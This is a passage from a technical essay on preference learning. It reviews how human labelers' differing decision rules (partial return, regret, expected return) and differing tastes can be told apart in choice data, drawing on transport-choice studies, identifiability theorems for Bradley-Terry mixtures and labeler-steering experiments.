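Here $L_n(\hat\theta_m)$ is the probability of person $n$'s choices under rule $m$, with the weights $\hat\theta_m$ that best fit the whole sample.

Under this procedure, the regret model can't specialise in people who hate high fares, because its fare weight has to suit everyone. Combining the models should therefore gain very little if people differ only in taste, but if they differ in rule, each model should still explain some people better than the other.

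The check could miss real differences in people's decision rules. If only a few people minimise regret, the regret model's weights will mostly reflect everybody else. Hancock and Hess acknowledge this problem and partly address it by also averaging over models that each contain two classes, which allows for different tastes before the averaging begins.

### Eleven simulated datasets

To test the check, Hancock and Hess simulated 11 datasets in which they knew how every choice was made. Each had 5,000 choices between car, air, rail and high-speed rail, which differed in cost, travel time and access time.

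The simulated travellers used up to four rules. Some maximised utility, some minimised regret by Chorus's logarithmic formula, and some minimised "pure regret". Pure regret replaces each logarithm with a maximum, as in the earlier version of the rule, but counts every competing option. The fourth rule, relative advantage, adds a bonus to an option's utility for each competitor. The bonus is the option's advantages over that competitor divided by the sum of its advantages and disadvantages.

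For each dataset, the researchers fitted the four rules separately, then all ten pairs of classes, including pairs in which both classes used the same rule. The table shows how much the log-likelihood improved over the best single rule.

| What differed between travellers | Datasets | Gain from the best two-class model | Gain from averaging the single rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 12 to 16 | 0 to 1 |
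| Tastes | 2 | 145 to 210 | 0 to 3 |
| Rules | 3 | 19 to 23 | 5 to 10 |
| Tastes and rules | 4 | 97 to 297 | 0 to 3 |

Averaging achieved between 24% and 44% of the gain from two classes when only the rules differed, but never more than 3% when tastes differed. A low percentage is a good sign that tastes matter, but it doesn't prove that everyone uses the same rule, because the percentage is also low when both tastes and rules differ.

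Averaging over the ten two-class models helps separate these cases. When only tastes differed, the model with the true rule in both classes received 77% of the weight in one dataset and 82% in the other. In two of the four datasets where both tastes and rules differed, the correct pair, utility and pure regret, received 73% and 76%. The other two datasets contained four groups each, so no two-class model could be correct. The best-fitting one received only 21% and 30%.

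The simulations also show that the best-fitting rule can be one that nobody uses. In two of the datasets where only rules differed, half the travellers maximised utility and half minimised pure regret. Logarithmic regret was the best-fitting single rule, probably because it lies between the other two, but averaging gave it no weight in either dataset.

Differences in rule alone were hard to detect. The gain of about 20 points from a second class wasn't statistically significant in any of the three datasets, given the 14 or so extra parameters. Partial return and regret, as Knox and colleagues define them, should be easier to tell apart, because they favour opposite options in pairs like B.

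### Commuters who differ in taste

Hancock and Hess then applied the check to real choices. They began with the British commuters from the earlier utility-and-regret study.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 9 | −3,367 |
| Regret | 9 | −3,371 |
| Relative advantage | 9 | −3,361 |
| Utility and regret | 19 | −3,107 |
| Utility twice | 19 | −3,118 |
| Regret twice | 19 | −3,111 |
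| Relative advantage twice | 19 | −3,105 |

Two utility classes fit 249 points better than the single utility model, without any second rule. The mixture of utility and regret fits 260 points better, and a researcher who compared only that mixture with the single utility model might conclude that 40% of commuters minimise regret. The mixture fits slightly better than two utility classes or two regret classes, but two relative-advantage classes fit better still.

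The estimated weights also suggest that the classes differ in taste. The weight on the logarithm of the fare was −11.6 in the regret class and −3.2 in the utility class. When the researchers fitted each rule separately to everyone, the regret weight was smaller in magnitude, at −4.1 compared with −6.0. Averaging those two models improved the fit over utility alone by only 0.01 points. Averaging all four single rules put all the weight on relative advantage, so it fit no better than that rule alone.

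Averaging over the two-class models gained 4 points, slightly more than in the simulations where only tastes differed. Hancock and Hess conclude that most of the improvement comes from differences in tastes, so decision rules may still differ slightly.

They found a similar result when they tested whether commuters ignore some attributes altogether. A latent class model implied that 58% ignored travel time and 37% ignored the fare, and improved the fit by 308 points. Averaging reduced both shares to zero and improved the fit by only 4 points. Some commuters probably care little about travel time, and a model that allows only one nonzero weight for it can only treat them as ignoring it.

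### Couples who differ in taste and rule

The other survey asked 2,358 people in 1,179 Swedish households whether they would accept a longer commute for a higher salary. They could keep their current situation, take the new one, or say they were indifferent. In some questions, the change also affected their partner's commute and salary. The survey produced 20,041 choices.

Of the single rules, logarithmic regret fit best, with a log-likelihood of −12,427. Pure regret was close behind at −12,438, and utility was far worse at −14,153. Averaging the single rules, with weights of 52% on pure regret, 42% on logarithmic regret and 5% on utility, improved the fit by 117 points. The best two-class model used pure regret for both classes and improved on the best single rule by 1,706 points, so tastes clearly differed as well.

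The 117 points are 7% of that improvement, more than in any simulated dataset where tastes differed. Averaging over the ten two-class models added another 410 points, and no model received more than a third of the weight. Hancock and Hess take this as clear evidence that people differed in both taste and rule. Comparing the fit of individual models would not have shown this, because no model with two different rules fitted better than both of the models that used one of those rules in both classes.

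The 410 points are weaker evidence than the 117. Averaging ten models with different weights lets the combined model describe many more than two kinds of taste. None of the simulated datasets had one rule and three or more taste groups, so the simulations don't show how much averaging would help with such data. Also, most of the weight in the average of single rules went to two versions of regret, so the differences in rule may be fairly subtle.

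### When rules look like tastes

Hess (2012), in *Rethinking heterogeneity*, argues that researchers may also make the opposite mistake and take different decision rules for varied tastes. He notes that adding single-attribute classes roughly halved the estimated spread in Danish drivers' value of time. That result fits his argument but doesn't settle it, because the new classes took in some of the drivers with the most extreme choices. This would narrow the spread whether those drivers followed another rule or just had extreme tastes.

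Simulations give clearer evidence because researchers know the true rule. *How to better represent preferences in choice models* (Balbontin, Hensher and Collins, 2018) describes earlier simulations by Collins in which some people ignored certain attributes. This distorted both the average and the spread of the estimated tastes.

When a class shrinks after researchers allow tastes to vary, the result is therefore ambiguous. Hensher, Collins and Greene (2013), in *Accounting for Attribute Non-Attendance and Common-Metric Aggregation*, suggest that some people who seem to ignore an attribute may give it a very small weight, which a model with varying tastes can capture. But the same model could also estimate a very small weight for someone who ignores the attribute entirely.

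Labelers who use different rules can produce exactly the same preference data as labelers who use one rule but have different reward functions. Suppose all the labelers have the same reward function, but half judge pair B by partial return and half by regret. An engineer who assumes that everyone judges by partial return can still fit their choices by allowing two reward functions. One is the true reward function, and the other consists of the advantages, 0 for the gamble and −1.1 for the safe option, which reproduce the choices of the labelers who judge by regret.

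The engineer would conclude that half the labelers don't care whether they win or lose, which is hard to believe about people playing for money. In a less familiar task, though, the second reward function might look reasonable. Changing the odds could reveal the mistake. If the chance of winning fell from 0.1 to 0.04, the gamble would no longer be the better decision, so labelers who judge by regret would choose the lost gamble with probability 0.46, but the second reward function would still predict 0.75.

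### A fair comparison and its cost

A fair test of whether labelers use different rules has to let values vary under every rule. The engineer can either give each rule several classes with different reward functions or let reward functions vary continuously within each rule. The engineer then compares this model with one that allows the same variety of values but only one rule. Comparing it with a model that has only one rule and one reward function is unfair, because any difference in values then counts in favour of the extra rules.

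Separate classes quickly add parameters. A model with $C$ classes and $p$ weights in each has $Cp+C-1$ parameters, including the class shares. The commuter model would grow from 19 parameters to 39 if utility and regret had two taste classes each. The delivery game has six rewards, so three rules with two reward functions each would need 41 parameters. If the 50 subjects were spread evenly over the six classes, each class would have about eight people and 300 answers.

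Preference learning can reduce this number because partial return, the change in expected return and regret can all be computed from the same reward function. The three rules could therefore share two reward functions, which would require 12 rewards and five class shares, or 17 parameters. This assumes that the same two sets of values occur among the followers of every rule.

If values vary continuously, the probability of a labeler's answers becomes

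$$P_n=\sum_m\pi_m\int\prod_t P_m(y_{nt}\mid r)\,f_m(r)\,dr,$$

where $f_m$ describes how reward functions vary among people who use rule $m$. This needs fewer classes but much more computation. The integral has no simple formula, so researchers approximate it by averaging over many randomly drawn reward functions. Under regret, each draw also requires a new set of optimal values, so 100 draws would mean solving the task 100 times at each step of the search.

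The larger model will almost always fit the original data better, so the engineer also needs a penalty for extra parameters or a test on new choices, which should come from the same labelers. In *Flexibility without foresight*, Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025) studied 400 people's everyday trips and 2,147 people's choices between vaccines. Models with latent classes or varying tastes fitted the original choices better than simpler models but didn't predict new people's choices any better. They did predict further choices by the same people better when the researchers used each person's earlier choices to estimate her class or tastes.

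For a new person, the model can only average over all the classes, which removes most of the benefit of having them. A fair test therefore needs several answers from each labeler, with some held back, and a record of who gave each one. Anonymous labels rule out such a test, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that they aren't enough to recover even the average reward across labelers whose values differ.

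Researchers can also reduce differences in values before collecting labels, as Knox and colleagues did by teaching every subject in the delivery experiment the same rewards. If a reanalysis by subject found that people in that experiment used several decision rules, differences in values would be a less likely explanation than they would be in a survey about people's own commutes. Some subjects may still have disliked hitting sheep more than the $50 penalty implied.

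## Can the labels reveal the rule?

More labels reduce sampling error, but they can't separate two explanations that predict the same choices. Suppose an engineer has so many anonymous labels that she knows exactly how often labelers choose each segment in every pair. Knox and colleagues showed what can be learned about the rewards from such data when everyone follows one known rule. If labelers may follow different rules, the engineer must also work out which rules they use and how many people use each. This is easy if she already knows the rewards, but much harder otherwise.

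### When the engineer knows the rewards

In pair A from the first section, one segment approaches a goal and the other moves away from it. In pair B, one segment is a good gamble that happened to lose and the other is a safe option. Suppose 30% of labelers judge by partial return, 50% by the change in expected return and 20% by regret. They share one reward function, and the engineer knows it.

Labelers who judge by partial return choose the approaching segment in pair A half the time, and everyone else chooses it with probability 0.982. In pair B, labelers who judge by regret choose the lost gamble with probability 0.750, and everyone else chooses it with probability 0.269. The overall rates are

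$$0.3\times 0.5+0.7\times 0.982=0.837\quad\text{and}\quad 0.2\times 0.750+0.8\times 0.269=0.365,$$

or about 0.84 and 0.37.

The engineer can run this calculation backwards. Two of the three rules make the same prediction in each pair, so each rate depends on the share of only one rule:

$$\pi_{\text{partial return}}=\frac{0.982-0.837}{0.982-0.5}=0.30,\qquad \pi_{\text{regret}}=\frac{0.365-0.269}{0.750-0.269}=0.20.$$

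The remaining 50% of labelers judge by the change in expected return. The engineer doesn't need to know who gave each label, and different people can label the two pairs if both groups are random samples of the same population. With 1,000 labels on each pair, the margins of error are about 5 percentage points for partial return and 6 for regret.

Some pairs of rates are impossible under any mix of the three rules. If both rates were 0.6, for example, the formulas would give shares of 0.79 for partial return and 0.69 for regret, which add up to more than 1. The engineer would then know that she had the wrong rewards, the wrong noise level or an incomplete list of rules.

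An error in the noise level can also go unnoticed. Suppose the engineer thinks labelers are twice as sensitive to differences in score as they are. She would expect rates of 0.12 and 0.90 for the two kinds of labeler in pair B, and would conclude from the same 0.365 that 31% judge by regret. The estimated share for partial return would hardly change, at 32%, so the estimates would not alert her to the error.

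### When the engineer doesn't know the rewards

If the engineer has to estimate the rewards too, she may find no sign of a mixture. A single rule can account for the 0.37 in pair B if she adjusts the size of the loss or the prize.

| Explanation of the 0.37 | Prize | Loss | Average value of the gamble | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% judge by regret, the rest by outcome | 20 | 1 | 1.1 | Gamble |
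| Everyone judges by outcome | 20 | 0.55 | 1.5 | Gamble |
| Everyone judges by regret | 3.5 | 1 | −0.55 | Play safe |

"Outcome" here covers both partial return and the change in expected return, which agree in pair B. The rate of 0.84 in pair A also doesn't show which rule or rules the labelers used, because it would be the same if everyone judged by the change in expected return and the penalty per step were 0.41 instead of 1.

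Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns rewards into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a person who always picks the segment with the higher total reward behaves exactly like someone with the opposite rewards who always picks the lower total. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because absurd explanations like the second can be about as simple as the true one.

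An engineer who considers only three decision rules avoids most of this problem, because none of the three assumes that people choose what they like least. But she has to justify choosing those three with evidence from outside the labels, such as psychological research.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes a similar ambiguity in labels from chatbot users. Each user compares a reply from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. A careful user who prefers the stronger model's reply 60% of the time will choose it 60% of the time. A user who always prefers it but answers at random in four cases out of five will also choose it 60% of the time. Knowing who gave each label doesn't resolve this, because both users choose the stronger model's reply equally often. Cai and Li solve this by using a few dozen labels from engineers or language experts to measure how often the stronger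 model gives the better reply.

For decision rules, the outside information can come from pairs on which all the rules agree. Suppose labelers also compare the safe option with paying a guaranteed fee of 1. The safe option is better by 1 under every rule, so labelers choose it with probability 0.73. If losing 1 mattered to them only as much as 0.55, the probability would be 0.63. The engineer can use this pair to measure how much the loss matters to labelers, then use pair B to estimate how many of them judge by regret. This also corrects for a wrong noise level, because the choice rates depend only on the rewards multiplied by the labelers' sensitivity. The method assumes that losing a coin in a bet is as bad as paying it as a fee.

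The same approach works for longer segments that share a start state and an end state and involve no chance. The values of both states cancel, so all three rules compare only the rewards inside the segments. In the delivery game, two three-step routes might connect the same two squares, with a coin on only one route. Marklund and Van Roy used shared end states to separate rewards from labelers' beliefs. Pairs that also share a start state reveal the rewards whatever mix of the three rules the labelers use.

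### Choice rates that no single score can produce

An engineer who doesn't know the rewards can sometimes tell that one score per segment isn't enough. Suppose labelers also see a segment in which the gamble from pair B wins.

| Comparison | Judging by outcome (80%) | Judging by regret (20%) | All labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won gamble over safe option | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Safe option over lost gamble | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
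| Won gamble over lost gamble | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If each segment had a single score, the won gamble's lead over the lost gamble would equal its lead over the safe option plus the safe option's lead over the lost gamble. Labelers would then choose the won gamble over the lost one at least 95% of the time, but they do so only 90% of the time.

These rates violate a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the condition holds for a family of models in which the chance of choosing an item rises with its lead in score. So replacing the logistic formula with another from this family wouldn't make a single score per item fit the rates.

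Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, apply this test with language models as the labelers. They asked seven models to compare every pair among 50 items, on four subjects: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every combination of model and subject, the violations were too large to be explained by any single ordering with random noise. The violations remained significant when the researchers held the wording of the question and the order of the options fixed.

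A violation isn't enough to identify its cause. As in the previous section, labelers who share one rule but have two different reward functions could produce the same rates. Research on social choice offers further explanations, including comparisons along several dimensions and noise that affects some items together.

Several orderings don't necessarily mean several sets of values, as Chawla and colleagues' own results show. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores. For the language model OLMo 3 7B, the mixture weights were spread as widely as they would be over 4.9 equally common orderings of cities by population. That question has a correct answer, so the orderings probably reflect different mistakes or ways of guessing.

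### How many groups can anonymous labels separate?

If one score per segment fails, the engineer can try a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, which gives each group of labelers its own scores, whether the groups differ in their rewards or their rules. Published results on whether anonymous labels can identify such a mixture concern different kinds of population, which is why they seem to conflict.

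Chidambaram and colleagues give a simple example in which the labels don't reveal the rule. Half the labelers have one reward function, and the other half have its exact opposite. If the first half choose an item with probability 0.9, the second half choose it with probability 0.1, and the average is always 0.5. A population in which everyone is indifferent would produce the same labels.

Other mixtures are hidden in the same way. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) discusses an example in which half the labelers like the first two items on a list, half dislike both, and everyone is neutral about the rest. In another population, half like the first item and dislike the second, and half feel the opposite. Every choice rate is 0.5 in both populations, so anonymous labels can't show whether the people who like the first item also like the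 second.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such failures are rare when there are exactly two groups and at least five items. Their result, called generic identifiability, means that the scores and group sizes have only one solution except in special cases, which have zero probability if the scores and sizes are drawn at random from a continuous range. Solutions that differ only in which group is called "group 1" count as the same.

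Counting unknowns shows why the number of items matters. With $n$ items, each of the two groups has $n-1$ free scores, because only differences between scores matter. The share of labelers in each group adds one more unknown, for a total of $2(n-1)+1=2n-1$. The data provide one choice rate for each pair of items, or $n(n-1)/2$ rates.

| Items | Choice rates | Unknowns with two groups |
|---|---|---|
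| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 |

Four items give seven unknowns but only six equations. Five items give more equations than unknowns, but the solution may still not be unique because the equations aren't linear. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrote them as polynomials and used algebra software to solve one numerical example with five items. It had exactly two solutions, the true one and the same one with the groups swapped. They then proved that if this holds for one suitable example, it holds for almost all others. For each additional item, the scores in both groups follow from linear equations.

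Binary choices from anonymous labelers can usually identify two groups if the engineer already knows there are two, but they can't identify an arbitrary distribution of reward functions. Suppose 60% of labelers share a reward function and 40% are indifferent. Now replace the indifferent labelers with two camps that have opposite preferences, each with 20% of the labelers. Together, the camps split evenly on every choice, just as the indifferent labelers did, so every choice rate stays the same. An engineer who allows only two groups will find the first population, even if the second is the real one. An engineer who allows any distribution can't tell which population is real, however many items she has.

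The problem is no easier if scores vary smoothly across people. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) assume that people's scores for the items follow a joint normal distribution. They want to learn which scores rise and fall together, so that a person's past choices can help predict her next one. They prove that with three or more items, infinitely many distributions fit any set of pairwise rates. Adding items doesn't help, because the rate for each new pair also depends on a new unknown, the spread of the difference between its two scores.

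Asking people to choose the best of three items can reveal differences between labelers that don't show up in pairwise comparisons. In the earlier example of a robot carrying a tray, suppose labelers see a fast clip, a medium one and a slow one. Half score the clips 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. The labelers split evenly on every pair of clips. When they choose among all three, 44% choose the fast clip, 12% the medium one and 44% the slow one. If everyone were indifferent, each clip would get 33%.

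A single choice among three items from each of many people identifies the whole distribution of reward functions if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the items vary enough along all of those features, and the items a person sees don't depend on her values. Chidambaram and colleagues take this result from earlier work in econometrics. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices also identify the normal distribution in their model.

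A result from Li and colleagues seems to contradict this. They show that rankings of $m$ items can't always identify $k$ groups if $m$ is at most $2k-1$, so two groups may require rankings of four. In their example, half the labelers rank four answers A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. Rankings of any three of the answers would look the same if half had ranked them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. But the two cases look the same only because the groups are equal in size. If 60% of labelers belonged to the first group, 60% would prefer A to B and 60% would prefer C to D. No split between the two alternative rankings would produce both percentages. The result shows that some mixtures are impossible to identify, but it doesn't imply that most are.

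Finite data are another obstacle. When Li and colleagues trained a small language model on simulated rankings, they could tell three or four groups apart no better than by guessing if they used pairwise comparisons, but they recovered the groups from longer rankings. Chawla and colleagues' method recovered up to four groups well from simulated comparisons but did worse with five.

The theorem for two groups also covers two decision rules, because each rule gives every segment a score. If labelers compare all pairs among five or more segments, the engineer can usually recover both sets of scores and the share of labelers who use each. But the special cases where this fails are more common with decision rules than with randomly chosen scores. For example, if partial return and the change in expected return agree on every segment in the dataset, the two groups have identical scores and the engineer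 can't recover their shares.

### What disagreement on one pair means

All these mixture models assume that labelers have preferences of a particular form. Saravanan and colleagues drop this assumption and examine what anonymous labels reveal about a single pair of items. In their model, a person may prefer either item or have no preference, and she may answer differently on different occasions. If she has no preference but must choose, she picks either item with equal probability.

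For each person, let $m$ be her probability of preferring the first item minus her probability of preferring the second. Three quantities then describe the population. The average of $m$, written $\mu$, measures which way people lean overall. The variance of $m$ between people, $\tau$, measures lasting disagreement. The average probability of having no preference is $\alpha$. The proportion of labels for the first item is $(1+\mu)/2$, so anonymous labels reveal $\mu$. The theorem states that $\alpha$ and $\tau$ can then take any non-negative values that satisfy

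$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|\quad\text{and}\quad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

These limits hold because a person who often has no preference can't also lean strongly to one side. In the mixture of rules above, labelers choose the lost gamble in pair B 37% of the time, so $\mu=-0.27$. The true value of $\tau$ is 0.15, but the labels are consistent with any value from 0, where everyone has the same tendencies, to 0.93, where nearly everyone has a firm preference.

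When the labels split evenly, $\mu$ is 0, which fits all three of the populations described in the first section.

| Population | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Two people disagree | One person contradicts herself | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

An engineer might average out the wavering when individual labelers are inconsistent, train a separate system for each camp when labelers are divided, or ask a clearer question when nobody has a preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if two populations have the same anonymous labels, any test that uses those labels to tell them apart is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

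The gap between the two disagreement rates in the table is always $\tau/2$, so we can estimate $\tau$ by asking some labelers the same question twice. In the mixture of rules, two different labelers disagree about pair B 46% of the time, and one labeler contradicts herself 39% of the time. Doubling this 7-point gap gives the correct $\tau$ of 0.15, up to rounding. Estimating $\tau$ for one pair with a margin of error of 0.1 would take about 400 people who answer twice, plus many single labels. Saravanan and colleagues therefore suggest collecting repeats for only a small part of the dataset.

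The method requires a labeler's second answer to be independent of her first, apart from her lasting tendencies. If all labelers remembered and repeated their first answers, none would contradict themselves, and the engineer would estimate $\tau$ at 0.93.

Repeated answers don't show why a disagreement lasts. Suppose the 20% of labelers who judge by regret were replaced by people who judge by partial return but enjoy betting. They add 2.1 to a gamble's partial return, so the lost gamble scores 1.1 and they choose it with probability 0.75. On pair B, $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ would stay the same. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that lasting disagreement may come from people's values or from how they interpret and carry out the task.

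Changing the odds, as in the previous section, would distinguish between these explanations. With a 0.04 chance of winning, the overall rate for the lost gamble would fall from 0.37 to 0.31 with the mixture of rules but stay at 0.37 with people who enjoy betting.

### What better data would reveal

Each addition to anonymous pairwise labels helps with a different part of the problem.

| Addition | What it reveals | What remains unknown |
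|---|---|---|
| Labeler IDs, with several answers each | Groups of labelers and their sizes | Why the groups differ |
| The same question asked twice | How much disagreement lasts | Whether it comes from values, beliefs or rules |
| An option to answer "same" or abstain | How many people have no preference | Why they have none |
| Choices or rankings of three items | Opposed groups that cancel out in pairs | Why the groups are opposed |
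| Shared start and end states, without chance | The rewards, whichever of the three rules people use | How many people use each rule |
| Pairs on which the rules disagree | The share of each rule, if the rewards are known | Differences in rewards between labelers |

Labeler IDs are useful even with few answers per person. Suppose every labeler judges three pairs like B. In the mixture of rules, 32% would never choose the lost gamble, 37% would choose it once, 21% twice and 10% all three times. Three of these figures are independent, since all four must add up to 100%. That is enough to solve for the two groups' choice probabilities, 0.27 and 0.75, and the second group's 20% share. The engineer doesn't need to know any rewards. With two answers per person, she would have only two independent figures, too few to solve for all three unknowns.

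Recovering each person's own reward function takes far more answers. Chidambaram and colleagues show that each person must compare at least as many sufficiently different pairs as the reward function has unknown weights. They consider this unrealistic for chatbots, whose reward functions have very many weights. In the delivery game, which has six rewards, each person would have to compare at least six such pairs, and the engineer would have to estimate that person's choice probability for each pair.

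A "same" option is more informative when the rules predict indifference on different pairs. A labeler who judges by partial return would answer "same" in pair A. A labeler who judges by regret would answer "same" when comparing a won gamble with a lost one, regardless of how much she values the prize or what she believes about the odds.

With forced choices, an engineer can use the same idea by making the stakes very large. Suppose 20% of labelers judge by regret, and 10% of all answers are random. Labelers would choose a certain gain of 20 over a certain loss of 1 about 95% of the time, falling short of 100% only because of the random answers. They would choose a won gamble over a lost one with the same payoffs only 86% of the time, because those who judge by regret are indifferent between the two. People who don't care about money would lower both rates equally, so they can't explain the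 gap. Values alone could explain it only if some people cared about money when it is certain but not when they win or lose it in a bet.

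## What studies of labelers show

Researchers need choices from real people to measure a mix of decision rules. The most direct evidence comes from five experiments in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people judge. Studies of people who label text mostly concern values, careless answers and different readings of the instructions, all of which can look like differences in decision rule.

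The five experiments used grid games in which a vehicle has to reach a destination. Subjects learned the rewards and then compared pairs of short segments. The researchers steered some groups towards a target rule and left others alone, then used the true rewards to check how well the rule predicted each group's labels. They measured the cross-entropy loss of the logistic model with the best-fitting scaling factor. They also counted how often a label matched the rule's own ranking, ignoring noise. The table gives this second measure for every group.

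| What the researchers changed | Target rule | Subjects (treated, untreated) | Untreated labels that match | Treated labels that match | Improvement in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | p < 0.01 |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | p < 0.01 |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | p < 0.01 |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | p < 0.01 |
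| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | p < 0.01 |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | None |
| Question only | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | p < 0.05 |
| Question only | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Not significant |
| Question only, game of chance | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Not significant |
| Question only, game of chance | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Not significant |

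### Showing people the numbers

In the first experiment, Mechanical Turk workers answered "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs of segments from the delivery game. One group saw each segment's partial return, called "score". Another saw its regret, called "opportunity cost", along with the best score possible from the start and the best score still possible after the van's moves. The untreated group saw only the segments. Nobody told the subjects to use the numbers, but their choices moved strongly towards the rule that matched the numbers they saw.

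The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups compared different pairs. One segment ended early in 46% of the pairs shown to the partial return group, 41% of those shown to the regret group and 21% of those shown to the untreated group. If such pairs are easier to predict, they explain part of the improvement.

An engineer couldn't use this method on a real task, because calculating the numbers requires the true rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and their other experiments use methods that don't need the rewards during labeling.

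### Training people to follow a rule

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, another online marketplace, and taught two of the three groups to calculate a quantity and judge by it. The partial return group calculated the "score so far", and the regret group calculated the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. Subjects practised on 18 pairs, and the researchers told them whether their answers to the last 12 were correct.

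Each subject then labeled 50 new pairs without feedback, and all groups labeled the same pairs. The trained groups answered "which path has the highest score so far?" or "which path has the highest biggest possible final score?", while the untreated group answered "Which path do you prefer?", so the trained groups differed from the untreated one in both their lessons and their question. Both trained groups matched their target rule more often than the untreated group did.

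The regret group actually learned an expected-outcome rule, because the biggest possible final score depends on what the van could still score. The game involves no chance and both segments in a pair start in the same place, so this rule and regret give the same ranking. The result shows that people can learn to look ahead, but not that they can learn to judge decisions separately from luck.

Comprehension tests may have made the groups less comparable. Based on these tests, the researchers excluded and replaced 9 of 19 people in the untreated group, 9 of 19 in the partial return group and only 1 of 11 in the regret group. The regret lessons may have helped people understand the game, or the regret group may have been more capable from the start.

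The engineer didn't always benefit when labelers followed the assumed rule. When the engineer assumed regret, labels from the regret group led to near-optimal driving more often than untreated labels did. But when the engineer assumed partial return, labels from the partial return group led to poor driving, probably because of the weakness that Knox and colleagues had found in partial return when few segments end early. Only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a segment that ended early. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 artificial labels on pairs in which one segment reached the destination early.

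### A new game after the training

In practice, an engineer would have to train labelers on a familiar task and then ask them about a new one. The third experiment tested this by giving subjects the same lessons with the delivery game and then switching to a game in which a spaceship has to reach Earth. Subjects learned the new game's different rewards before labeling.

The partial return training carried over well, with a match rate of 86% compared with 60% in the untreated group. The regret training had no effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a demanding rule and then a second game tired people out. The regret group averaged 2.4 on a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, compared with 1.2 for the partial return group. The regret group also rated its own skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0.

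These answers are weak evidence of exhaustion, because 2.4 is close to 1, which meant "very easy." The researchers also point out that the untreated group already judged much as regret predicts, so there was little room to improve. Its labels matched regret 73% of the time, and training had raised the match to only 75% in the delivery game.

The regret group's labels did not fit regret any better than the untreated group's, but they still led to near-optimal behaviour more often. Each group had ten people, so this difference may be due to chance.

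### Changing only the question

Changing the question takes much less effort than training labelers. In the fourth experiment, the untreated group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage partial return, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage regret. The researchers had proposed several questions and chosen these by vote.

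The question about immediate outcomes raised the share of labels that matched partial return by 10 percentage points, less than half the effect of training. The question about decision-making made no significant difference. In both experiments on wording, the reward functions learned from the reworded groups' labels did better in most comparisons, but the researchers judged this from graphs and did not test it.

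The fifth experiment added chance to the delivery game. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another, randomly chosen one. Entering is a good decision when the destination is far away and a bad one when it is near. As in pair B from the first section, a good decision can turn out badly, so regret and the change in expected return favour different segments. One group answered the question about decision-making, and another answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The second question was meant to make people consider the reward and where the van ended up.

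Neither question moved people significantly towards the rule it was meant to encourage. The question about decision-making even lowered the share of labels that matched regret, from 66% to 61%, though not significantly. The question about which path to start with was meant to encourage judgments by the change in expected return, but it significantly improved the fit of regret instead.

People in that group may not have switched to regret. Their labels had a lower loss than the untreated group's under both rules, as we would also expect if they had understood the game better or paid more attention. Labels from the decision-making group in the fourth experiment also fitted both regret and partial return slightly better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods did more than teach people the rewards, because each target rule usually fitted its own group best. This argument is convincing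 for partial return, where the effects were large, but not for small changes that appear under both rules.

### What people did without any steering

In all four experiments without chance, the untreated groups' labels matched regret more often than partial return. The gap was 7 percentage points in the first experiment and between 13 and 15 in the next three.

The first of these groups, which was untreated, probably adds no new data to the earlier delivery study, because the two datasets are almost certainly the same. The delivery study had 50 subjects and collected 375 of its labels in a second round. The untreated group had 42 subjects in one round and 8 in another, and its second round also produced 375 labels. That leaves 29 new people in three groups, whose labels confirm that untrained subjects don't simply add up the rewards they see.

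What they do instead is less clear. Only the game with tunnels can separate regret from the change in expected return, and the labels from its ten untreated subjects matched the two rules 66% and 68% of the time. With about 500 labels, a difference of 2 points is too small to favour either rule.

As in the earlier delivery study, group averages can also hide differences between individuals, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report no results for single labelers.

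A related problem is that their significance tests treat hundreds of labels as independent, although each person gave up to 50 of them. In the later experiments, each treated subject labeled the same pairs as one untreated subject, so researchers could compare the groups person by person. A sign test would give p = 0.002 if the treated person matched the target rule more often in all ten comparisons, and p = 0.02 if this happened in nine. The effects of training on partial return are probably large enough to pass such a test, but the effects of wording might not be.

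### Should everyone learn the same rule?

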